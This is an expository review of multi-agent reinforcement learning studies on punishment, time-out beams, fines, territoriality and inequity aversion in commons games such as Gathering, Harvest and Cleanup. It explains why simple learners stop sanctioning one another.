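Perolat and colleagues argue that a group whose members keep shooting each other manages its resources better because each time-out temporarily removes a harvester. If twelve agents score 120 hits in an episode, an average of three are absent at any moment, leaving nine to pick apples. Patches that would otherwise have gone bare can then recover. According to the regrowth table, nearly every empty spot in a fairly full patch fills again within 25 steps.

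This works even if no agent learns restraint, and whichever agent the beam hits, as long as that agent would otherwise have been picking apples.

Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without a beam. Peace was then perfect by definition, but sustainability ended considerably lower, and the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode. This is good evidence that the beam caused the recovery, but weaker evidence of how it did so. The beam thinned out the harvesters, but the threat of a hit might also have kept agents away from each other's patches. A run that removed agents at random, as often as the beam did, would separate the two effects.

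### Territory and inequality

A lone agent has no reason to exhaust its own supply, and Perolat and colleagues found that an agent trained alone on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without doing so. An agent that could keep all others out of part of a larger map would be in much the same position. To test whether an agent would use the time-out beam this way, they gave it to only one of the twelve agents.

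That agent learned to hold a territory. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them off with the beam and generally kept a healthy stock of apples there. The eleven agents without beams had most of the map to themselves and stripped it of apples. Across repeated runs, the tagger collected more apples than they did. Perolat and colleagues note that similar territories have also appeared in real fisheries and in laboratory games with people.

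They then gave every agent a beam again and built four maps to vary how easy it was to defend a region. In two, walls enclosed each region except for a single entrance. A third had two extra entrances per region, and the fourth had no inner walls at all. Harvests were more unequal on maps where it was easier to keep others out.

The reason was that some agents learned earlier than others. On the maps with single entrances, the first agent to learn to guard a region took a large share of the apples. The others eventually caught up where all regions were equally rich, but not on a map where one region had denser apples, which therefore grew back faster. On the two maps that were harder to defend, learning early brought no lasting advantage. All the agents started with the same abilities, so small differences in when they learned were enough to produce a lasting gap, at least where one region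 was richer.

### Too much tagging, where theory expects too little

Perolat and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams comparing agents that tag with agents that don't. After 3,000 episodes, taggers earned more than non-taggers, however many of each there were. A self-interested agent should therefore always tag, and the only equilibrium is for everybody to do so. But the group's average return was highest when seven of the twelve agents didn't tag.

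In the commons game, agents tag too much because tagging benefits the tagger, whereas theory predicts too little punishment in the token game. Banning tagging would not be the solution, since a group with no taggers did worse than one with five.

In the diagram from episode 500, when agents were still learning not to use the beam, turning one tagger into a non-tagger lowered the returns of all the others, whether or not they tagged. Tagging therefore already benefited the rest of the group while individual agents were giving it up.

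By episode 3,000, the interests of the two types had diverged. Once there were more than five non-taggers, turning another tagger into a non-tagger still hurt the other non-taggers but helped the remaining taggers. This is probably because taggers face less return fire when fewer agents shoot, while non-taggers lose some of the protection that time-outs give their shared apples.

### Whether this counts as punishment

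A time-out lowers its target's payoff whenever there are apples to pick, but it is costly punishment only if it also lowers the shooter's payoff, which depends on how many apples the patch has. Shooting when apples are plentiful does lower the shooter's payoff, and agents stopped doing it in the first phase. Most of the shots they learned to fire later could be expected to make up the shooter's loss within 25 steps, so they were closer to robbing a rival of apples than to costly punishment.

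Punishment in the ordinary sense also responds to an offence, and nothing in the commons game connects the beam to overharvesting. If anything, an agent gains more by removing a neighbour that harvests faster, but the gain is the apples that neighbour would have harvested.

The agents could hardly have punished past offences. Each chose its actions from its current view of the map, with no memory of earlier steps, and all other agents appeared in the same red. The view could show another agent standing among the last few apples, but not whether that agent had stripped another patch 50 steps earlier or whether the two had met before. Players in the token game, by contrast, saw exactly what each of the others had contributed.

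The run with a single tagger suggests that being hit did not teach agents to harvest less. If it had, the beam would have worked as a punishment whatever the shooter's reasons. The eleven other agents had thousands of chances to learn from time-outs, yet they kept stripping every part of the map that the tagger left unguarded. At most they learned where not to go. The tagger protected the apples in its corner by keeping the others out.

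Perolat and colleagues conclude more broadly that trial and error alone may sometimes be enough for a group to manage a shared resource, without the bargaining and reasoning that people use. Their results support this if managing the resource means only making the apples last. The agents did this by keeping some of the group out of the game, and on the maps with defensible regions, a few agents took most of the benefit.

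### Later games with a beam

Having fewer active agents helped in the commons game because there were too many harvesters. In a game where the group needs everybody's work, the same beam should do harm. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) built such a game, Allelopathic Harvest, in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*. Twenty-four agents share 685 berry plants in five colours. Berries of one colour ripen faster the more plants there are of that colour, so everybody gains if the group replants the whole map in a single colour. But replanting takes time that an agent could spend eating, and different groups of agents prefer different colours. An agent earns 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

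An agent can also zap another with a beam, which removes the target for 200 steps, but the zapper must then wait 200 steps before zapping again. Agents settled on a common colour more thoroughly when Köster and colleagues removed the beam. When the researchers instead added walls that divided the map into quarters, agents had less room to escape and had to compete for nearby berries, and they zapped each other more.

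This is a harder test of whether agents use a beam to enforce a rule. An agent takes on the colour it last planted, so others can see who is working against the emerging convention. The agents also had a form of memory, which those in the commons game lacked. The beam could have helped the group to agree if agents had aimed it mainly at those that planted the wrong colour. Köster and colleagues do not break down the hits by target, but overall the beam made agreement harder. This may be partly because every hit removes a potential planter for 200 steps.

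When the map was all one colour at the start of each episode, and so highly productive, the agents learned not to zap or replant at all, even though most of them would have preferred another colour. This agrees with the results from Gathering, where abundance also kept agents peaceful.

The territorial solution has since become part of a standard set of tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) collects more than 50 games for testing how trained agents behave among strangers. One of them, Commons Harvest: Closed, has rooms full of apples that a single agent can defend by zapping. In some tests, the agents share the map with visitors that never zap and always overharvest, and they do well if they keep these visitors out. In a version called Partnership, defending a room takes two agents, and each must rely on the other to guard its own entrance and leave enough apples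 to regrow.

Agents could in principle share a room by taking turns, which would produce as many apples and divide them more evenly. Agapiou and colleagues report that they have never seen agents learn this on their own. Their scoring would not reward turn-taking either, since it uses only the average return, regardless of how the agents divide it.

Agapiou and colleagues also changed the beam in Allelopathic Harvest so that it resembles a warning followed by a penalty. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark on it. A second hit within 50 steps removes the target for 25 steps and takes away 10 reward. The mark lets other agents see that the target was recently zapped, but not whether it deserved to be. They note that agents could use this beam either to punish or to compete for berries.

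Selfish agents may not protect the apples in a room even when they can defend it. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt several of these games to run much faster and trained agents with different kinds of reward.

| Average return | Agents rewarded individually | Agents sharing one reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 342 |

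The rooms barely helped the selfish agents, which earned 71 with them and 67 without. One possible reason is that a zapped agent in these versions reappears elsewhere on the map, without the long absence of the 2017 game. Zapping then hardly reduces the number of harvesters, so it largely loses the effect that had saved the apples. But Guo and colleagues do not report how often agents zapped, so it is also possible that the selfish agents never learned to guard a door.

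The walls alone offered some protection. When Guo and colleagues mixed selfish agents with cooperative ones, one selfish agent could do severe damage on the open map. Severe damage on the closed map took more than one, because an agent that had emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) used the same software and counted how often agents zapped. They trained the agents to maximise a common objective that combines everyone's expected reward. A setting called α determines how much fairness matters. At 0 the objective is the total, and as α grows it gives more weight to whoever is worst off. In Harvest, zapping fell towards zero under every algorithm they compared except one that maximised the total and a closely related one with a mild preference for fairness.

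Early in training, the agents exhausted the apples sooner as they got better at picking them. Later, they kept apples on the map until the end of the 500-step run without relying on the beam.

This looks like the first phase of the commons game, but the agents had a different reason to stop using the beam. In 2017, each agent wanted apples for itself and gave up the beam while apples were plentiful. The agents that Xu and colleagues trained all pursued the same goal, so taking apples from another agent helped them only if it also served the group. Their zap also only moved its target to a random starting point. One would therefore expect these teammates to zap less, and the decline is weak evidence of whether selfish agents would give up a beam that removed their rivals for 25 steps.

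In Cleanup, where somebody has to clean the river before apples can grow, the same kinds of agents zapped less as training went on but did not stop completely. They levelled off at 50 to 100 zaps per 500-step run, alongside about 200 cleaning actions. The totals do not show whether they were zapping agents that had neglected the river.

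## Fines in Cleanup and Harvest, and the agents that envy made into enforcers

In 2018 Hughes and colleagues replaced the time-out beam with a beam that imposes a fine. A hit takes 50 reward from the target and 1 from the agent that fired. In the token game, by comparison, each token spent on punishment removed only three. A miss takes no reward from either agent. An apple is worth 1, so a single hit can cancel all the reward an agent has gathered. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained seven selfish agents in a version of Harvest with the same fine, and the agents earned about 30 each over a whole episode.

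### One game needs work, the other restraint

Hughes and colleagues had five agents play each game in episodes of 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field and depend on water from a separate river. New waste appears in the river on about half of all steps, until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that level, so no agent can eat until one has cleaned. Agents then have to keep cleaning, because up to 500 new pieces of waste can appear in an episode. Cleaning earns no reward and keeps the cleaner away from the apples.

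Apples in Harvest regrow only near other apples, as in the 2017 commons game, but the rates differ between the two games. The waiting times below follow from Harvest's rates, assuming the neighbouring apples stay in place.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |

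The apples start in clusters joined by thin links. A careful agent picks where they are dense and leaves the linking apples alone.

People who play Cleanup face much the same incentives as the agents. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that everyone in a human group does better if all cooperate than if all defect, but that each player does better by free-riding on cooperators than by joining them.

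### Selfish learners with a fine at hand

Hughes and colleagues trained selfish independent learners that could fine one another, but the agents still did badly in both games. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Harvest, selfish agents ate their apples at step 46 of 1,000 on average, so they stripped the map almost immediately. In the same study's five-agent Cleanup, a selfish group earned 248 per episode, while a group whose members were also rewarded for the others' earnings earned 1,530, though its poorest member got nothing.

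With only two players, selfish agents keep the river partly clean. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained ten such pairs, and in every pair one agent cleaned while the other ate nearly all the apples. If the cleaner stopped, it would lose the few apples it had, and no third agent could take over. In a larger group, each agent can wait for another to do the work. In the open-ended Cleanup of *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues saw fewer and fewer language-model agents clean over successive trials. One agent wrote in its notes that it planned to harvest and leave the cleaning to others.

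### Envy and guilt as parts of the reward

Hughes and colleagues then changed what the agents were trying to maximise. They borrowed a model of inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games. In a group of N, an agent i values the payoffs r₁ to r_N at

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

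where both sums run over the other agents j. The first sum measures how far others are ahead of the agent, and the second how far it is ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues call aversion to being behind "envy" and aversion to being ahead "guilt". They got their strongest results with an envy weight α of 5 and a guilt weight β of 0.05.

Suppose four agents have collected 10 apples each and a fifth has 18. If a selfish agent fines the leader, its utility falls from 10 to 9. An envious agent with α = 5 and no guilt starts with a utility of 10 − (5/4) × 8 = 0. After the fine it has 9, the leader has −32, and the three others are each one ahead of it. Its utility is now 9 − (5/4) × 3 = 5.25, so it benefits immediately, even if the leader never changes its behaviour. With the other numbers unchanged, the envious agent gains by fining any leader more than 3.8 apples ahead.

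The formula needs one change for a game that lasts many steps. Agents eat at different moments, so a step-by-step comparison would put whoever had just eaten an apple ahead of everybody else. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

e_j(t) = γλ × e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t).

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. At every step, the agent receives its own reward minus the envy and guilt terms, calculated from these totals.

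Because of the running total, even a guilt weight as small as 0.05 can matter. If γλ were 0.95, an apple would count as 1 now, 0.95 on the next step and so on, for a total of 20. An agent already ahead of everyone else that ate one more apple would incur 20 × 0.05 = 1 in guilt, which cancels the reward from the apple. With a somewhat larger weight, eating would be a net loss. Mohamed and colleagues ran into this problem when agents with a strong guilt term stopped eating altogether. They also object that each agent has to see everyone else's rewards, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but rarely possible outside one.

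### One enforcer among five in Harvest

In Harvest, a single envious agent among five was enough to make the apples last. It fined agents that took too many, and the group ate considerably more apples over the episode than five selfish agents did. Giving all five agents guilt, rather than one agent envy, brought only a small improvement.

However, the agents lost much of the gain to fines. Each hit destroys 51 reward, so ten hits destroy as much reward as a group gets from 510 apples. Hughes and colleagues report that agents lost "huge amounts" this way, and compare this with laboratory experiments in which people's use of punishment leads to large losses.

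The formula contains only earnings, so it is not obvious why the fines should fall on overharvesters. One reason is that an agent stripping a patch is usually earning more than the others at the time. Hughes and colleagues suggest two more. An agent that keeps away from the enforcer also leaves the apples there alone, which is what cooperation requires, and enforcers have reason not to hit one another because the target may hit back. But their mathematical argument for envy assumes, rather than derives, that defectors are hit more often.

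Envy can also make agents harm others that have done nothing wrong. In a smaller game, Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one of which started with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's uncollected apples. Pressing it earned no apples, so selfish agents did not press it, but envious agents did. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a related criticism, that inequity aversion may treat a defector and a cooperator alike if they earn the same.

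It is also unclear whether the enforcer benefited from enforcing. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked for each agent type's payoffs in mixed groups, since those would decide which type evolution favoured. The published results give totals for the group. The four selfish agents shared the benefit of the surviving apples without giving up any reward to fine others, so the enforcer may well have earned less than they did.

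### Guilt in Cleanup

Envy did not help in Cleanup, but guilt did, even without fines. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a high return. An agent that is ahead can quickly narrow the gap by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others to eat.

This worked only when most of the group had the guilt term. The term gives selfish agents no incentive to clean, so they can keep eating while the others clean. Both the NeurIPS reviewer and Hughes and colleagues point out this weakness.

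Even where all agents have guilt, it needs some cooperation to build on. Hughes and colleagues show this with a simple model of short-term payoffs. Cooperators earn c, defectors earn a larger amount d, and x of the N agents cooperate. The average payoff is then

d − (d − c) × x/N.

If guilt costs a defector g times its lead over this average, the defector is left with

d − g × (d − c) × x/N.

That is less than c only when x/N is greater than 1/g. With g = 2, for example, cooperating becomes the better choice once more than half the group already cooperates. According to Hughes and colleagues, early training in Cleanup produces several cooperators, so guilt can sustain cooperation. In Harvest, agents first learn to eat as fast as possible, so a defector has few cooperators to be ahead of.

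### Why fines teach restraint better than work

Overharvesting happens at a particular time and place, so an enforcer can fine the agent responsible as it happens. Most of the agent's alternatives are better than overharvesting. It can wait, walk away or pick from a denser patch, all of which spare the threatened apples.

A free-rider in Cleanup is at fault for not cleaning. After a fine, it might avoid the enforcer, leave the field or eat less, but none of these removes any waste. It would still have to discover cleaning by trial and error, and cleaning would still earn it nothing. Hughes and colleagues accept that punishment might push agents to try new behaviour, but note that it does not directly make cleaning more attractive. The beams also have a short range, as Wei and colleagues note, so an agent at the river has to stop cleaning and walk to the field before it can fine anybody there.

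Timing also matters for the enforcer. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal in Harvest, its benefit disappeared, and the same happened when they delayed guilt in Cleanup. Since the agents still received the penalties, this suggests that inequity aversion helps largely by making learning easier, and not just by changing which outcomes agents prefer.

Without a delay, an envious agent's penalty shrinks as soon as its beam hits an agent that was ahead, so it learns to fire at such agents. A delay moves that drop to a time when the envious agent is doing something unrelated, such as walking across the map. It then no longer reliably fines others when they overharvest, so they cannot learn what to avoid.

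### Later tests of inequity aversion

Results since 2018 have been mixed. *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi, 2023) used open-source copies of the two games with the same fine. The table compares its results with those of Wei and colleagues and of Mohamed and colleagues. Maps and training methods differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

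| Test | Agents | Selfish group's total reward | Inequity-averse group's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Cleanup | 2 | 120 | 140 |
| Alamiyan-Harandi and colleagues, Cleanup | 5 | 471 | 402 |
| Mohamed and colleagues, Cleanup | 5 | 248 | 964 |
| Wei and colleagues, Harvest | 2 | 490 | 430 |
| Alamiyan-Harandi and colleagues, Harvest | 4 | 622 | 495 |
| Mohamed and colleagues, Harvest | 7 | 211 | −1,935 |

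Only one of the six tests, a Cleanup test with five agents, shows a clear gain. The poorest inequity-averse agent earned 96, while the poorest agent in the selfish group earned 5. The gain was smaller in a larger group, where seven inequity-averse agents earned 345 and seven selfish ones earned 313. For the groups of three and seven, Mohamed and colleagues' tuning set the envy weight to zero, which fits the 2018 finding that envy doesn't help in Cleanup.

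Some of the failures are weak evidence. In the Cleanup test shown for Wei and colleagues, the cleaning beam failed half the time. Alamiyan-Harandi and colleagues describe their agents as guilty, but the weights they list are 0.05 for the envy term in their formula and zero for the guilt term, so it is unclear which of the two they tested.

The collapse in Mohamed and colleagues' Harvest is more informative. The average total reward of −1,935 is possible only if agents fine one another, and it is equivalent to roughly 40 hits per episode. The total varied very widely between runs. With nine agents, the average fell to −12,818.

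The formula offers a possible explanation. If five envious agents have 10 each and one is fined, it falls 50 behind each of the others. With α = 5, its envy penalty is (5/4) × 200 = 250, and fining any of the other four would reduce that penalty considerably. One fine can therefore set off more. A selfish target has no envy penalty to reduce, so a lone enforcer among selfish agents is much less likely to start a feud. Mohamed and colleagues gave all seven agents the same preferences, but they also used a different learning algorithm and a larger group, so the number of envious agents may not be the whole explanation.

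### What selfish agents did with the fine

Hughes and colleagues' study shows that groups of selfish agents failed even though they could fine one another. It doesn't show that selfish agents learn not to fine, because it gives no count of how often they fired. They might have stopped firing or kept hitting the wrong targets.

Wei and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In their two-player Cleanup, returns were negative at the start of training because untrained agents often fired at random. All the agents, including the inequity-averse ones, then quickly learned not to punish each other. Much of this change was just accidental shots disappearing, as in the early phase of the 2017 experiment. Still, none of the groups later used fines to get the river cleaned, although with two players there were no bystanders to share the benefit.

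In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) likewise found that adding a punishment action to standard independent learners often failed to produce cooperation in four other games. Punishers in those games lost as much reward as their targets, so punishment was far less effective per unit of reward given up than the 1-for-50 fine.

Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the research on Cleanup more optimistically. They write that agents learn to punish free-riders once the beam is combined with an additional system, such as inequity aversion. But Hughes and colleagues found that envy brought no improvement in Cleanup and that guilt worked without punishment.

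### Fines and time-outs as tools

A fined agent keeps eating, so replacing the time-out with a fine removes most of the competitive motive for firing. Some of that motive may remain, because a rival that has learned to keep its distance leaves more apples near the shooter. But the shooter has to wait for the rival to learn, whereas a time-out removes the rival from the patch at once.

Fines also make it easier to tell why the apples last. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the recovery in the 2017 commons game to the exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint. In Harvest with fines, all five agents are present throughout. If the apples last longer, the agents must be eating less or eating in different places, though some of the difference could come from time spent firing and dodging.

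The drawback of fines is that the lost reward goes to nobody, whereas other agents can collect the apples that a target misses during a time-out. A group can therefore manage its apples well and still end up with a low total reward.

Not all later versions of the games use the fine. According to *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), the beam in Melting Pot's Clean Up removes a player for 50 steps. An agent can therefore gain from firing it because the rival is gone, as in 2017, even though the game has almost the same name as the one with fines.

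## Why an independent learner stops punishing

An agent that fines a neighbour loses reward immediately, while any benefit comes later, mostly through what the neighbour learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for the loss but very little of the benefit. This is probably the main reason selfish agents stop fining one another, though there are other obstacles. Experiments with agents that do account for others' learning only partly support this explanation.

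### What the punisher's update counts

Suppose an agent pays c to fine a neighbour for overharvesting, and the fine lowers the chance that the neighbour overharvests in each later episode by q. An episode of overharvesting costs the punisher b, and the punisher weights each episode by s relative to the one before. Its expected gain from the fine is

−c + w + q × b × (s + s² + s³ + …) = −c + w + q × b × s/(1 − s),

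where w is anything it gains before the current episode ends, for example because the neighbour runs off and leaves some apples behind.

Suppose the cost is 1 and, for illustration, w = 0, q = 0.02, b = 5 and s = 0.95. Then s/(1 − s) is 19 and the later benefit is 0.02 × 5 × 19 = 1.9, so the punisher gains 0.9 from the fine after subtracting the cost.

A policy-gradient learner makes an action more likely if the rewards that follow it in the same episode are better than usual, and less likely if they are worse. This fine changes those rewards by −c + w, which is −1. The remaining benefit of 1.9 arrives as about 0.1 extra reward in each later episode, whether or not the agent fires in that episode, so training credits it to whatever the agent does then. Adding up rewards past the end of the episode would not help much, because the usual discounting reduces a reward 1,000 steps away to almost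 nothing.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "naive learner" as one that treats its opponent's policy as fixed when it computes its update. This assumption sets q to zero, however well the learner's fines work.

Agents that pay others to cooperate face the same problem, since paying also has an immediate cost and a delayed benefit. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a game called Escape Room. An agent earns a reward of 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever, which reduces that agent's reward by 1. Selfish agents either stayed where they were or rushed to the closed door. Ordinary policy-gradient learners that could also pay each other sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely across 20 runs. Delayed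 credit therefore makes it hard to learn to use such tools, though not impossible in a game this small.

A time-out can avoid the problem. The apples that a tagged rival would have picked during its 25-step absence are part of w, so an ordinary learner credits them to the tag. This is why the 2017 agents could start tagging again without learning anything about deterrence.

### Bystanders, stray shots and unexplained fines

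Even an agent that traced every consequence of a fine might not find it worth imposing. In a group of one offender, one punisher and three bystanders, the punisher's choice depends on whether everyone can enjoy the benefit in full or they have to divide it.

| Expected gain from the fine | Punisher | Each bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone but the offender gets the full benefit | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Punisher and bystanders divide the benefit | −0.525 | 0.475 |

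In the top row, the punisher gains from punishing but would gain more if a bystander punished instead. In the bottom row, it loses, even though punishing raises the four agents' total payoff by 0.9. Better credit assignment would not remove this second-order free-riding, in which agents leave the punishing to others.

The calculation also assumes that the offender learns something from the fine. Early in training it usually can't, because untrained agents fire at random. Suppose that stripping a patch earns an agent 4 apples and holding back earns it 2, and that either way it loses 5 on average to stray shots. The totals are −1 and −3, so stripping the patch is still better by 2. Random fines might teach the agent to keep away from others, but they give it no reason to stop stripping patches.

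Dasgupta and Musolesi compared several kinds of population. Early in training, the populations with direct punishment punished the most but had the lowest levels of punishment aimed at defectors. Their agents punished more as they learned to aim at defectors, because punishing then became rewarding. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes a game in which agents that eat forbidden berries carry a visible mark. Punishing an unmarked agent reduces both agents' reward, and the paper reports that such punishment faded once agents acted less randomly.

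Tang and colleagues tested what happens when poorly aimed punishment continues. Their agents fined any action that a trained network rated as harmful to them. When the researchers replaced that network with an untrained one, the group's reward, not counting fines, fell in all four games.

| Group reward before fines | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 |
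| Snow clearing | 119.6 | 31.8 |
| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 |

In the Coin Game, an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. Agents that picked up both colours equally often would average a combined reward of zero, which is about what these agents earned. An untrained network may consistently favour certain actions, so this tests arbitrary punishment, not purely random punishment.

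Timing makes the problem worse. In the 2017 commons game, agents began to exhaust the apples only after they had mostly stopped firing, so there was little punishment of overharvesting for any agent to learn from.

A fine aimed at a real offender may still fail if the offender cannot tell which action caused it. Suppose an agent strips a patch and the punisher needs 30 steps to reach it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy-gradient update gives the offence 0.74 times as much blame as the agent's last step before the fine. Training can separate the offence from the harmless steps that follow it only over many episodes in which those steps also occur without a fine. Agents with no memory also cannot take the offence into account when they react to the fine.

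These obstacles reinforce one another because the offender learns from punishment only if it is consistent, and consistent punishment is worthwhile only if the offender learns. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about strategies that depend on detecting defectors. Learning to detect defection and learning to respond to it depend on each other, and the signals between them arrive very late.

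### Contributors, defectors and punishers

Dong and colleagues also calculated the exact gradients for a one-step game with ten agents. A contributor pays 1 to add 3 to a public good, which all participants share equally, whether or not they contributed. An agent can instead stay out and receive 1.

If all ten agents contribute, each earns 2. If one defects, it earns 2.7, because the other nine contributions produce 27, which is split ten ways. If everyone defects, each earns 0 and would do better by staying out. Once most have left, contributing can again be the better choice. In a group of two, for example, a contributor gets back 1.5 of the 3 that its contribution produces, more than the 1 it put in. Cooperation among agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, accordingly rose and fell in cycles.

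Dong and colleagues then added punishers, which contribute and also pay 0.35 for each defector to take 2 from it. This is a severe threat. Nine punishers would take 18 from a lone defector that had gained 0.7 by defecting. But agents still learned not to punish. If agent j defects with probability θ_j, the pull on agent i towards punishing, minus the pull towards contributing without punishing, is

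−k × (the sum of θ_j over all other agents),

where k is the 0.35 that a punishment costs. If each of the nine others defects 20% of the time, this comes to −0.35 × 1.8 = −0.63. It is negative whenever anybody might defect, and zero when nobody does. From every starting point, the population lost its punishers and then its cooperation. Changing the main parameters by 20% made no difference.

Dong and colleagues attribute the loss of punishment to second-order free-riding. However, each agent's gradient treats the others' behaviour as fixed, so the formula includes the cost of punishing but not the benefit. It would therefore be negative even with two agents, when there is nobody to free-ride on a punisher. Agents also gave up fining in the two-player Cleanup games of Wei and colleagues, which fits this explanation. The lack of credit for punishment's benefit is enough by itself to end punishment,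 though in a larger group free-riding would remain after fixing it.

In another version, punishers also fined contributors that did not punish. This gave an agent surrounded by punishers an immediate reason to punish, since it would otherwise be fined. One of the three training runs shown reached stable cooperation, and the exact gradients confirmed that a population made up mostly of punishers would stay that way.

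Dong and colleagues' own remedy was homophily, the tendency to resemble those who are already similar. Contributors and punishers both contribute, so the model also pushed them to treat defectors alike, by converting members of the less common type to the more common one with a probability of 0.2. Where punishers are the majority, this push can outweigh the cost of punishing and make cooperation stable again. The safe range of starting points was larger than with fines for non-punishers. But where punishers are the minority, homophily pushes them to stop punishing, so it can protect punishment that is already common but doesn't explain how punishment becomes common.

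They also tested a learned version in Cleanup and Harvest. An agent could reward or fine another by giving up a tenth of the amount the other gained or lost. Agents were grouped by what they did in the game, such as cleaning or harvesting, and an extra training term encouraged each agent to hand out the same rewards and fines as others in its group.

With five agents in Cleanup, some learned to reward cleaners after about two million steps while others left this to them, and the group's return rose and fell. Later, agents near the apples rewarded cleaners and penalized agents that stood beside the waste without cleaning it. From about 3.9 million steps, cooperation was stable, and two agents cleaned while three harvested. By then the harvesters were rewarding the cleaners and no longer penalizing anyone. Without the homophily term, the method did worse than every other method in the comparison,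 with both five and ten agents.

The fines were thus a temporary stage before payment. The agents also pursued more than their own reward, much like the envious agents of 2018. The results show that homophily can sustain sanctions, but not that selfish learners would adopt homophily.

### Punishment that cooperators cannot give up

*Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of punishment on its targets from the punisher's decision to use it. The study places 10,000 agents on a grid, where each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0. A defector facing a cooperator earns 1.1, and the cooperator loses 0.1.

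The agents use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. The situation is the number of cooperators among an agent and its neighbours, from zero to five, and the agent chooses only whether to cooperate or defect, so its table has 12 values. Punishment happens at random, with a 20% chance each time an agent cooperates. The agent then punishes every defector next to it and loses a fixed amount of reward for each one.

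Without punishment, about 47% of agents cooperated. When punishers gave up little of their own payoff, cooperation rose smoothly as the penalty grew, but when they gave up more, it changed abruptly. When each punishment reduced the punisher's payoff by 0.4, cooperation died out at a penalty of 0.62 but reached a high level at 0.63. Below that threshold, punishment was worse than no punishment, because agents could avoid the loss from punishing only by ceasing to cooperate.

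Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance and history. With a penalty of 1 and a cost of 0.525, cooperators took over in one run and disappeared in another with the same settings. When Zhao and colleagues gradually raised the cost and then lowered it, the level of cooperation at a given cost depended on whether the cost was rising or falling.

In the run that succeeded, cooperation spread in clusters. Agents learned to cooperate if there were at least two cooperators among themselves and their neighbours, and to defect otherwise. A compact cluster could therefore grow at its edges, while an isolated cooperator switched to defecting. Cooperators inside a cluster also have few defectors to punish, so they lose little reward by punishing.

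In this model, only defectors are penalised, and the penalty comes in the same round as the offence. Simple learners responded well when the penalty was severe enough. This suggests that the difficulty lies in the punisher's learning rather than the target's, at least when it is clear what the penalty is for. The study cannot show whether agents would choose to punish, because they never have that choice.

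### Agents that anticipate others' learning

If missing credit is the main problem, agents that take others' learning into account should keep using sanctions where ordinary learners give them up. Yang and colleagues designed such an agent, LIO, though it can only reward others, not punish them. After each episode, the recipients update their policies and everyone plays another episode. LIO then works out how the rewards it gave changed those updates, and how the updates changed its own reward. This lets LIO credit the rewards it gives for their effects in the next episode.

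LIO agents came close to the best possible result in two- and three-player Escape Room. In two-player Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other collected almost all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards. Ordinary learners that could give the same rewards learned to clean but then competed for the apples, which left the pair worse off. In Escape Room, LIO agents stopped rewarding others when it brought no benefit, but kept rewarding those who pulled the lever.

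These results support the account of delayed credit, but payments differ from fines. An agent has to keep paying a partner that cooperates, but it only has to fine a partner that defects. A learner that has deterred its neighbours from defecting may therefore have few chances to practise punishing them. Yang and colleagues point out that the cost of an incentive can drive the incentive to zero before its effect becomes measurable. Fines would carry the same risk.

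In a prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, an LIO agent rewarded the other agent for cooperating but defected itself. Their combined reward was about −3, lower than the −2 from mutual cooperation.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing punishment. Its agents remember a whole series of episodes and can see an opponent change from one episode to the next. The training method, COALA-PG, credits an action with rewards from all the later episodes in the series.

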